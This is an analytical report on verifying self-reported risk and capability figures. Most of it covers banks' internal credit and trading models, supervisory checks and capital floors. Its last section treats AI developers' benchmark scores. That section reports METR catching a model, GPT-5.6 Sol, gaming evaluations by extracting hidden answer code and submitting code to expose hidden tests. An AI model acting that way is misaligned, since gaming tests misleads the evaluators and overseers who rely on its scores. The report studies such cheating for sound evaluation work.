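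American regulators proposed their version in March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026).

Even when the rules are in force, supervisors may have few models to test. Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that risk managers expected the use of internal models to increase only slightly, on a limited number of desks.

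### Default probabilities from credit default swaps

Trading results test a bank's view of its own positions. Market prices can also test its ratings of borrowers, at least those large enough for investors to trade their debt or shares.

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, known as the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. A seller who only wanted to break even would charge the expected yearly loss, which is PD times LGD. Dividing by LGD gives

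PD ≈ spread / LGD

With a spread of 1.2% a year and a loss given default (LGD) of 60%, the implied probability of default (PD) is 2% a year. If a bank reports a PD of 0.8% for the same company, the gap is −1.2 percentage points.

The checker has to assume the LGD, because the spread depends only on the product of PD and LGD. An LGD of 40% would give a PD of 3% from the same spread. The most widely traded swaps also last five years, so the resulting PD is closer to a five-year average than to the chance of default in the next year.

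A larger problem is that sellers charge more than the expected loss. Companies tend to default in recessions, when the seller is probably losing money on other investments too, so sellers add a risk premium. The formula wrongly treats this premium as a higher chance of default.

In an invented example, the chance of a good year is 80% and the chance of a bad year is 20%. The company's PD is 0.5% in a good year and 3% in a bad one, so its true average is

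0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%

Suppose sellers mind losing a euro in a bad year twice as much as in a good one. They will price the swap as if the bad year had a weight of 0.4 against 0.8 for the good year, or one third against two thirds. The PD implied by the price is then

2/3 × 0.5% + 1/3 × 3% = 1.33%

A bank that correctly reports 1% would appear to understate the PD by a quarter. The premium also changes over time. If a panic makes sellers mind bad-year losses four times as much, the implied PD rises to 1.75%, although the company is no more likely to default.

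### Default probabilities from share prices

Share prices offer another estimate, again based on Merton's comparison of a company's assets with its debts. Nobody can observe the market value of all the company's assets, V, or its volatility, σV. A checker can observe the total value of the shares, E, and their volatility, σE, and can find the debt, D, in the accounts. If all the debt is due in one year and r is the risk-free interest rate, two equations connect these quantities:

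E = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−r) × N(d₂)

σE × E = N(d₁) × σV × V

where d₂ = (ln(V/D) + r − σV²/2) / σV and d₁ = d₂ + σV

The first equation treats the shares as a right to whatever remains after the company repays its debt. The second converts asset volatility into share volatility. The checker solves the two equations for V and σV. The company is then d₂ standard deviations from default, and its implied PD is N(−d₂).

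A company might have shares worth €31.4 million, share volatility of 47.5% a year and debt of €70 million, when the interest rate is 2%. Solving the equations gives assets of €100 million with a volatility of 15%, so d₂ is 2.44 and the PD is about 0.7%. The PD is very sensitive to asset volatility. With the same assets and debt, a volatility of 20% would raise it to 3.7%.

This PD also includes a risk premium, because the calculation assumes that the assets grow at the risk-free rate. If investors expect growth of 6%, the chance of default falls from 0.7% to about 0.3%. Expected growth is hard to estimate, but a checker can avoid estimating it by looking up how often companies with a similar d₂ defaulted in the past. The checker then needs a long default record again, though one covering many companies and not just the bank's own borrowers.

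For these reasons, a difference in level between a bank's PD and a market-implied one is weak evidence of underreporting. Changes relative to similar companies are more useful. If one borrower's spread doubles while its competitors' spreads stay the same, and the bank leaves its PD unchanged, a supervisor can reasonably ask why, because a general change in the risk premium cannot explain the increase.

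### Stress tests with and without risk weights

Share prices can also help check a whole bank. In a regulatory stress test, supervisors specify a severe recession, estimate the bank's likely losses or collect the bank's own estimates, and see whether enough capital would remain. They usually measure the remaining capital against risk-weighted assets, so low risk weights make the test easier to pass.

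Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared American and European stress tests with an alternative that uses public market data. Their method estimates how far a bank's shares would fall in a market crash, from how they have moved with the market before. If W is the value of the shares after the crash, D is the bank's debt and k is the required ratio of equity to assets, then

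shortfall = k × (D + W) − W

The regulatory tests and the market-based method produced similar loss estimates, and both predicted banks' losses reasonably well when stress followed. But the regulatory tests required much less capital than the market-based method, and the amounts later proved inadequate. Acharya and colleagues attribute the difference in capital to risk weights.

For example, suppose a bank has debt of €950 billion and equity of €50 billion, and both methods predict a loss of €30 billion, leaving €20 billion of equity. If its risk-weighted assets are €350 billion, its capital ratio after the loss is 5.7%, and it passes a test with a minimum of 5%. With k set at 5.5% of all its remaining assets, it would need €53 billion of equity and be €33 billion short.

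Both methods give the same loss in this example, so the bank fails because the second method requires capital against all assets equally, not because it uses market prices. A supervisor who thinks a well-secured mortgage is safer than a loan to a struggling company could reject that standard and still accept the loss estimate based on market prices. The finding that the lower amounts of capital proved inadequate, especially in the European sovereign debt crisis, is stronger evidence against the risk weights. European rules let banks give their governments' bonds a weight of zero, so a bank could hold many of them with hardly any capital.

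### When prices mislead

Critics of market-based checks reply that prices can be wrong. Bank share prices were high and stable in early 2007, so a measure based on recent prices would have given little warning of the crisis. In a panic, prices can fall too far. A bank's shares may also fall because investors expect lower profits, even if they do not expect more of its borrowers to default.

Some prices come from thin markets. Dealers may quote a spread for a company whose swaps rarely trade, and one large order can move that spread. Large banks are dealers in these swaps, so a checker should find out whether the bank being examined supplied any of the quotes.

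Expected rescues distort the prices of banks' own debt. Suppose a bank has a 3% chance of failing within a year, but investors believe the government would repay its creditors in two out of three cases. Creditors then face only a 1% chance of loss, and the spread implies a PD of about 1% before any risk premium. That may price the creditors' risk accurately, but it leaves out the risk that taxpayers bear. The risk premium raises the implied PD and the expected rescue lowers it, and neither effect can be measured from the spread alone. Share prices can help, because rescues usually protect creditors better than shareholders. If a bank's shares imply a much higher chance of failure than its swaps do, an expected rescue is one possible reason.

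## What follows a failed check, and how firms react

A gap between a bank's rating and an outside signal gives the supervisor a reason to act, but it seldom shows what is wrong. Under EU law, supervisors must investigate when a bank's estimates differ greatly from those of its peers. They must correct the bank's approach if it understates the capital requirement and real differences in risk do not explain this. Their options range from asking for an explanation to withdrawing permission to use the model. The stronger measures protect the bank's creditors sooner but discard more of what the bank knows about its borrowers.

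### The supervisor's options

Asking the bank for an explanation takes little effort and is often sufficient, because many gaps come from a different definition of default or unusually safe customers. But the capital requirement does not change while the supervisor waits for the answer. The bank also chooses which evidence to present, and a bank with good statisticians can probably defend a fairly wide range of probabilities of default.

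In an inspection, the supervisor's staff recalculate the estimates from the bank's own records, which can reveal the cause of a gap. The European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes an error that inspectors found at several banks. A bank should estimate its long-run default rate as the average of its yearly rates, but some banks instead divided all their defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower numbers. In the review's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The average of the seven rates is 3.1%, but the incorrect method gives only 2.7%, because the years with low default rates have more borrowers and so count for more. Inspections need many skilled people and can take months.

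If inspectors think a probability of default (PD) is too low but cannot say by how much, they can add a margin to it. This immediately increases the capital the bank must hold, but it also penalises borrowers that the bank rated correctly. A bank that expects a 20% margin can also cancel it out by reporting a PD of 0.42% instead of 0.5%, since the margin brings the figure back to about 0.5%.

A multiplier increases the whole capital requirement by a fixed proportion, which is how the trading rules respond to too many exceptions. It is quick to apply and keeps the bank's ranking of its risks. But it does not repair the model, and it adds no capital for a risk the model leaves out, because the requirement being multiplied includes nothing for that risk.

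If the supervisor withdraws permission to use an internal model, the bank returns to fixed risk weights. The supervisor then loses the bank's private knowledge of its borrowers, and the bank's capital requirement may rise suddenly when it can least afford it. Withdrawal can even reduce the capital required for risky borrowers. A company with a 2% probability of default has a risk weight of about 115% under the IRB formula, compared with a fixed weight of 100%.

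A floor lets the bank keep its model but limits how far the model can reduce the bank's required capital. It protects against errors that nobody has found yet, but it also treats some safe loans as riskier than they are.

The table applies these measures to the €100 million loan from the first example, with a reported PD of 0.5%. If the true PD is 1%, the correct requirement is €7.39 million.

| Measure | Capital on the loan |
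|---|---|
| None, or a request for an explanation | €5.57 million |
| Floor at 72.5% of the fixed weight | €5.80 million |
| PD raised by a fifth, to 0.6% | €6.04 million |
| Requirement multiplied by 1.2 | €6.68 million |
| Inspection that finds the true PD of 1% | €7.39 million |
| Permission withdrawn, fixed weight of 100% | €8.00 million |

### The Targeted Review

The ECB used nearly all of these measures in its Targeted Review. In 200 investigations at 65 banks, its teams recorded over 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them in the two most severe of four categories. For lending to households and small companies, the teams found at least one severe problem with the PD in 67% of investigations, and at least one with the LGD in 95% of the investigations that examined it.

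These numbers do not measure strategic underreporting. Some deficiencies arose because the rules were unclear or national supervisors had interpreted them differently, and others concerned documentation or data. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, though some needed restrictions.

The ECB's follow-up depended on the problem. If a bank had made a defensible choice but explained it poorly, the ECB asked for more analysis or better documentation. If the method clearly broke a rule, the bank had to change it. More than 40% of these obligations had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and about a third had longer ones. The ECB therefore also imposed temporary restrictions, called limitations, where a flaw was making capital too low. It included at least one limitation in 74% of its 253 decisions.

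The limitations, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, were expected to raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total for the models examined. At the 8% minimum, that is €22 billion of capital. The median bank's ratio of common equity, the highest-quality capital, to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.51 percentage points. The median investigation raised the risk-weighted assets it covered by 10%, but the average was 26%, so a few increases must have been very large. The ECB warned that these figures were estimates, partly because the obligations would change the models again.

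Loss given default (LGD) was particularly hard to estimate reliably for lending to large companies and other banks, because there were too few defaults. In several cases, the ECB did not allow the LGD to fall below the standard value, which was 45% for unsecured loans. In a few cases where it also doubted the estimated probabilities of default, it used the fixed-weight requirement as a floor. The ECB considered these floors milder than withdrawing permission to use the model, since the bank could decide whether to repair the model or give it up. The banks' average LGDs moved closer together as a result, but this is poor evidence of better measurement, because a common floor brings estimates together whether or not it is accurate.

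The ECB also set new multipliers for 30 banks' trading models, based on how many deficiencies remained and how severe they were. The average addition to the base of 3 was 0.63, or about 21%. The new multiplier was higher than the previous one for half of the banks and lower for eight.

Before the inspectors arrived, some banks improved their models, withdrew applications for new models that would not have met the rules, or asked to return to simpler methods. The estimate of €275 billion does not include these early reactions, so the review's full effect on capital may have been larger or smaller than that.

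### What supervisors do with benchmarking results

The yearly benchmarking exercise is supposed to alert supervisors to doubtful estimates. For its June 2026 report, the EBA asked supervisors what they had concluded about 87 banks. On average, they judged almost half of the estimates adequate. They considered 10% to 13% unjustifiably low in several portfolios, but rarely considered more than 5% unjustifiably high.

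Underestimates were therefore at least twice as common as overestimates. Honest mistakes alone should produce roughly equal numbers of each, and the safety margins that banks must add should make overestimates more common. The imbalance fits the incentive to underreport risk, although supervisors probably also look harder for underestimates.

The EBA asked supervisors how they had used the results, and in 49% of responses they said they had not used them to identify new underestimation. According to the EBA, in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the problem through existing measures and the IRB Roadmap, its programme for making banks' models more alike. This is plausible, given how many obligations the ECB had imposed, but it also means that supervisors often learned little new from benchmarking and that known problems can last for years. Banks were supposed to complete most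 of the Roadmap's changes by January 2022. In September 2025, some were still using models that did not fully comply, partly because a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use a repaired model.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee's output floor limits how far a bank's models can lower its total capital requirement. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets once with its models and once with standard weights. It must then use the model total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. If the models give €130 billion and the standard weights give €200 billion, the bank has to use €145 billion, which requires another €1.2 billion of capital at the 8% minimum.

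Reporting slightly lower PDs no longer reduces this bank's total, because the floor already determines it. But the bank also loses its reward for distinguishing safe borrowers from risky ones. The floor also doesn't affect a bank whose PDs are too low but whose total is still above 72.5% of the standard one.

The EU is introducing the floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the eventual increase in risk-weighted assets at about 8% on average. One form of relief partly defeats the floor's purpose, because it lets a bank calculate the floor with a weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if the PD from the bank's own model is 0.5% or less. A bank that reports a PD of 0.5% instead of 1% on the €100 million loan also lowers the floor.

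European officials disagree about whether to make the relief permanent. The European Commission is expected to propose legislation in the first quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Commission Communication On The Competitiveness Of The Banking Sector*. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, played down abolishing the floor, but said the floor was especially hard on European banks because so many of their customers have no credit rating and depend on bank loans (The Business Times, *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*). The ECB's supervisors support the floor. The French supervisor wants lasting relief, while the Finnish and Dutch supervisors resist it (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion,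 according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

In the United Kingdom, the floor is due to start on 1 January 2027 and to reach its full level in 2030.

In March 2026, US banking agencies instead proposed that banks with at least $700 billion in assets stop using internal models to calculate capital for their loans (Orrick, 2026). These banks could still use models for trading risk, without an output floor, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. If the Federal Reserve approves the proposals in this form, a low PD will no longer reduce the capital these banks must hold against a loan.

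### When understating risk pays

Suppose a bank knows that the PD of the €100 million loan is 1% but reports 0.5%, which saves €1.82 million of capital. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits and other borrowing, the saving is worth about €182,000 a year. If the supervisor has a 30% chance of detecting the understatement in any year, honesty pays only if

0.30 × penalty > €182,000

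The penalty must therefore exceed about €607,000, more than three times the yearly gain.

Correcting the PD does not count towards this penalty, because a correction only stops further savings. With a 30% chance of detection each year, an understatement lasts 3.3 years on average. A bank that only has to correct its PD when caught keeps about €607,000 in savings from those years.

Honest banks sometimes fail checks too. If the chance of a false alarm is 5%, an honest bank faces the penalty in one year out of 20 on average, and understating raises the chance of a penalty by only 25 percentage points. To deter understating, the penalty then has to exceed €182,000 / 0.25, or €728,000, and honest banks would pay about €36,000 a year on average. A weaker test requires a larger penalty. With the strictest correction for correlated defaults, a backtest had only a 19% chance of catching a bank that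 had halved its PDs. Even ignoring false alarms, the penalty would then have to be about €958,000.

A supervisor could require extra capital instead of imposing a fine, but the increase would have to be large. For the penalty to cost the bank €607,000 in one year, the supervisor would have to demand about €6.1 million more capital, which is more than the whole requirement the bank reported for the loan. The largest increase in the traffic-light system for trading models is one third. Applied to this loan, that increase would cost the bank about €186,000 a year, so it would have to last more than three years to cost €607,000.

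The yearly gain and the penalties depend on the extra cost of capital, which economists dispute. If that cost were five percentage points instead of ten, both would halve. The supervisor would still have to demand about €6.1 million more capital to impose the penalty in one year, because the penalty and the bank's cost for each extra euro would fall by the same proportion. A bank may also fear damage to its reputation or closer supervision, which are hard to price.

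### Audits, floors and the choice of model

Edward Prescott's *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (2004) applies this reasoning to a supervisor who can discover a bank's true risk only through a costly audit. The supervisor should concentrate on banks that report low risk, since a bank gains nothing by overstating its risk. Random audits can be enough to deter false reports if the penalty is large. In the example, with a penalty of €2 million and audits that always find the true risk, auditing about 9% of low reports would remove the gain from understating risk.

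A bank that has lost all its capital, however, cannot pay a penalty. Jürg Blum's *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (2008) therefore recommends a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, whatever risk the bank reports. The minimum reduces the amount a bank can save by understating its risk, and it leaves shareholders with more to lose if the supervisor catches the bank. But it also makes safe banks hold more capital than their risk would justify.

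Jean-Edouard Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019) examines banks that can choose between an accurate risk model and an optimistic one. Because audits are expensive, the best capital requirements vary less with reported risk than they would if the supervisor knew the true risk. This reduces the reward for reporting low risk, so fewer audits are needed. Colliard also shows why a supervisor may knowingly accept an optimistic model. A national supervisor that thinks international requirements are too high can effectively lower them by letting its banks use optimistic models.

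Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz argue in *Regulating a Model* (2019) that more monitoring isn't always better. In their analysis, a bank can build several models and show the supervisor only the one it prefers. Monitoring can uncover the others, but a bank that expects this builds fewer models and so learns less about its own risks. The supervisor has to weigh the benefit of finding hidden models against the loss of information the bank would otherwise have produced.

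These results are theoretical and assume that banks calculate their advantage more precisely than most probably do. They still help explain why the Basel rules combine inspections, penalties and floors, since each covers a weakness in the others.

### How banks respond to penalties

Sizova found that banks with more exceptions were less likely to switch to a stricter trading model, the opposite of what the penalties are intended to achieve. Among 17 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2019, each additional exception in the previous year reduced the chance that a bank would report a new model in a given quarter by about 10 percentage points, and the chance that it would switch to a stricter one by about 4 points. Of the 252 model changes the banks disclosed, 146 lowered their capital requirements.

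This may be because accepting a temporary multiplier was often cheaper than adopting a model that would prevent the exceptions. From late 2013, some banks disclosed how model changes affected their capital requirements. Looser models reduced the requirement by more than $125 million on average, and stricter ones raised it by just over $50 million. The extra capital that banks needed because of exceptions averaged at least $11 million over the whole period, and five of the banks never needed any.

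Sizova's evidence that exceptions made banks less willing to change their models is weaker. To test for causation, she combined differences in supervisors' legal powers with stock market volatility. This method works only if those powers affect model changes only through exceptions, but a supervisor with more powers could also block or demand a new model directly. Banks may also postpone changes during a crisis because their staff are busy or approval takes longer.

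The changes banks made after a penalty were not very successful. Banks normally had fewer exceptions with stricter models, but they had about five times as many when they adopted those models while already facing a multiplier. They may have made only small improvements, or conditions may have worsened faster than they could adjust. Exceptions were less frequent where supervisors had more training, so the quality of supervision may matter as much as the size of the penalty.

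Sizova also warns that newer rules halve the largest addition to the multiplier, from 1 to 0.5. The base has also halved, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest proportional increase is still one third.

Banks can also respond by changing whom they lend to. Behn and colleagues found that banks in Germany that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights. Lending grew most to companies with low reported PDs, as the reform's designers had intended. But those companies' PDs also understated later defaults the most. The new loans were at least as risky as loans under the old rules, yet required much less capital.

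## Checking what AI developers report about capabilities

An AI company that releases a new model usually publishes capability reports, which are the model's scores on tests such as fixing software bugs or answering science questions. A bank gains from reporting a low probability of default (PD), but an AI company usually gains from reporting a high score, because high scores attract customers and investors. The incentive can reverse for dangerous capabilities, because a high rating is supposed to trigger safeguards. Outsiders can check a score much faster than a PD, because they can rerun a test in days.

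Published scores for AI models can seldom be checked against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. This doesn't show that anyone misreported, because the organisations may have run the tests differently. Readers usually cannot find out, since 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

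### What to settle before comparing scores

A checker first has to establish exactly what the developer or evaluator is claiming. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a large collection of mathematics problems. The score is actually the accuracy that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller selection of those problems. Someone who tested GPT-5 on the whole collection would get a different number even if neither tester made a mistake.

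The checker also has to use the same version of the model that the developer tested. Most outside assessments rely on publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), but a developer may have tested an internal version. The harness, the software around the model that sets its tools and memory, can matter even more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many tests itself, reports that changing only the harness altered GPT-5's score on a test of bug fixing by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch also found that some companies that host models for others cut answers short or returned errors. An evaluator who counts these as wrong answers will understate what the model can do.

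The number of attempts has a large effect too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A developer that reports the 83% figure is being honest if it also gives the number of attempts.

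Next, the evaluator should run tasks that the developer has not seen, because the model may have learned the answers to public ones in training. The evaluator then has to work out how far chance could have moved the score. For a single run of n questions and a score of p, the standard error is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 85% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. If the gap between the developer's score and the checker's is too large for chance to explain, the checker should look for differences in model version, test harness, number of attempts and tasks before suspecting the developer of misreporting.

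### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into simple turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

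| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra did better with these features and no reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort. Its best score with them also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without them.

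OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

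OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models, which is a good reason to prefer them for measuring what a customer can get done. They are also more relevant to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would presumably use the best harness available. But they make it harder to compare companies. As Epoch points out, an evaluator who adapts the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses and now publishes both scores with labels. An outsider therefore measured the 99.9%, but the rated company designed part of the test setup.

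The 37-point gap between the headline scores is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that anyone misreported. The error came when people compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That makes the improvement look like 92 points. In the Standard harness alone, it was 55 points, which is still very large.

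On its launch page, OpenAI also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. He doesn't mention a harness in the quotation, but the figure comes from the Provider Adapter. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it excludes those who gave up or failed.

### Scoring a model that cheats

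An evaluator can keep the model and the harness the same and still get very different results, depending on what counts as success. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR tests models on over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

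METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it submitted partial work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
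|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The results differ so much partly because the two higher ones lie far beyond the length of the tasks. An invented example shows why. Suppose the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length, and the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks is P. The time horizon in hours is then

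8 × 2^( ln(P / (1 − P)) / ln(1.5) )

A success rate of 55% gives a time horizon of about 11 hours, 80% gives 86 hours and 90% gives 342 hours. If an evaluator reclassifies a few attempts at the longest tasks, the estimate can move from about a day of work to several weeks, although nobody has given the model a task that long.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes the time horizon too low for a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, though finding a way around a test is also a skill, and a worrying one. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The intervals don't help with this choice, because each covers only the effect of chance under one rule.

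METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement seems reasonable, but it is not a fully independent check, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication.

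### Do developers' scores survive a rerun?

The simplest check is to rerun the developer's test. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, for models that eight companies released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
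| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The median absolute gap is 1.4 points, smaller than any of the standard errors, and no gap is larger than its own standard error. Epoch concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

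This test allows larger gaps than it needs to. Much of a standard error of two or three points comes from having only 198 questions, because a different selection might have been easier or harder. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so luck in the selection affects both scores equally and does not change the gap between them. Suppose a model always answers 158 of the questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its standard error from the selection of questions is about 2.3 points, but its score varies by only about 1.1 points from one run to the next. If a developer ran the benchmark once and an evaluator averaged 16 runs, a gap of 2.3 points would be hard to attribute to chance. An evaluator using the larger standard error would accept a gap of up to 4.5 points.

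Real models may be less consistent than this. Epoch ran one model with various prompts and settings and got scores between 74% and 80%. The scores varied by a similar amount when it changed nothing between runs.

Developers' published scores may also be slightly high. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch used another evaluator's result that the company had endorsed. Of the other seven published scores, six were higher than Epoch's, and on average the seven were 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher only about 6% of the time. Developers probably know better than outsiders which settings suit their models, and some may publish their best run. The evidence makes large exaggeration on this test unlikely, but an exaggeration of one or two points would be hard to detect.

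A broader comparison, from a research fellow's project at SPAR, an AI safety research programme, is less reliable. The project matched developers' scores with independent ones on several tests and found that the developers' were 5.0 points higher on average. But its methods page, *How We Built This*, describes a gap of only 0.2 points as typical, between the developer's 83.7% for a model called MiMo-V2-Flash and Artificial Analysis's 83.5%. These two statements are unlikely to both be right. The project used language models to match the scores, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method.

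Some gaps clearly exceed sampling error. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch believes that it and Anthropic used different settings, but it could not identify the differences because evaluators often do not publish their prompts.

### Accurate scores on chosen tests

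A developer can report accurate scores and still give a misleading impression, because it chooses which tests to publish. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests in DeepSeek's report, but on CAISI's own set of tests it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

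CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures. On its scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means that Opus had about three times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance, Opus would have about a 75% chance. The two were only a point apart on GPQA Diamond, but Opus scored 60% and DeepSeek's model 44% on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, in which models translate programs into another programming language.

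The eight-month lag depends on CAISI's choice of tests, just as the two-month lag depends on DeepSeek's. CAISI's choice deserves more trust because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and two of them were not public. But although CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, it has a stake in the outcome because it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI.

CAISI found a similar pattern in July with another Chinese model. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's capability lay roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, when the models used similar amounts of text. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with a standard error of 4.0. The standard error of the difference is

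√(4.5² + 4.0²) = 6.0

The difference of 19 points is more than three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 was half a point ahead. Part of the disagreement may come from Z.ai's condition about similar amounts of text, which CAISI's comparison may not meet. CAISI tried to be fair to the model. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, reproduced the company's published results on two tests, and used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

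### Tests that are less independent than they look

Rerunning a public test can reproduce a developer's score even when that score overstates the model's capability. Many models may have been trained on data from the tests, and most developers do not track or disclose this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 200 questions and can solve 70% of the rest, it will score 76%. The developer and an outsider will both get that result, so comparing their scores will not reveal that it is six points too high.

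This has become a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs from 12 public software projects. Outsiders have widely used it to compare developers, including OpenAI, which produced this version in 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the test was increasingly contaminated by training data. OpenAI had also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

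A model can still pass a faulty check if its solution happens to meet the check's requirements, or if it has seen the original solution. This makes scores close to 90%, such as the 89.6% CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, hard to interpret.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some checks required details that the instructions never mentioned, which makes scores too low. Others tested so little of the requested change that incomplete solutions could pass, which makes scores too high. These audits are useful, but OpenAI also competes on the tests it audits. A developer has more reason to look for faults in a test when its own models do badly, so outsiders need to see which tasks it rejects and why.

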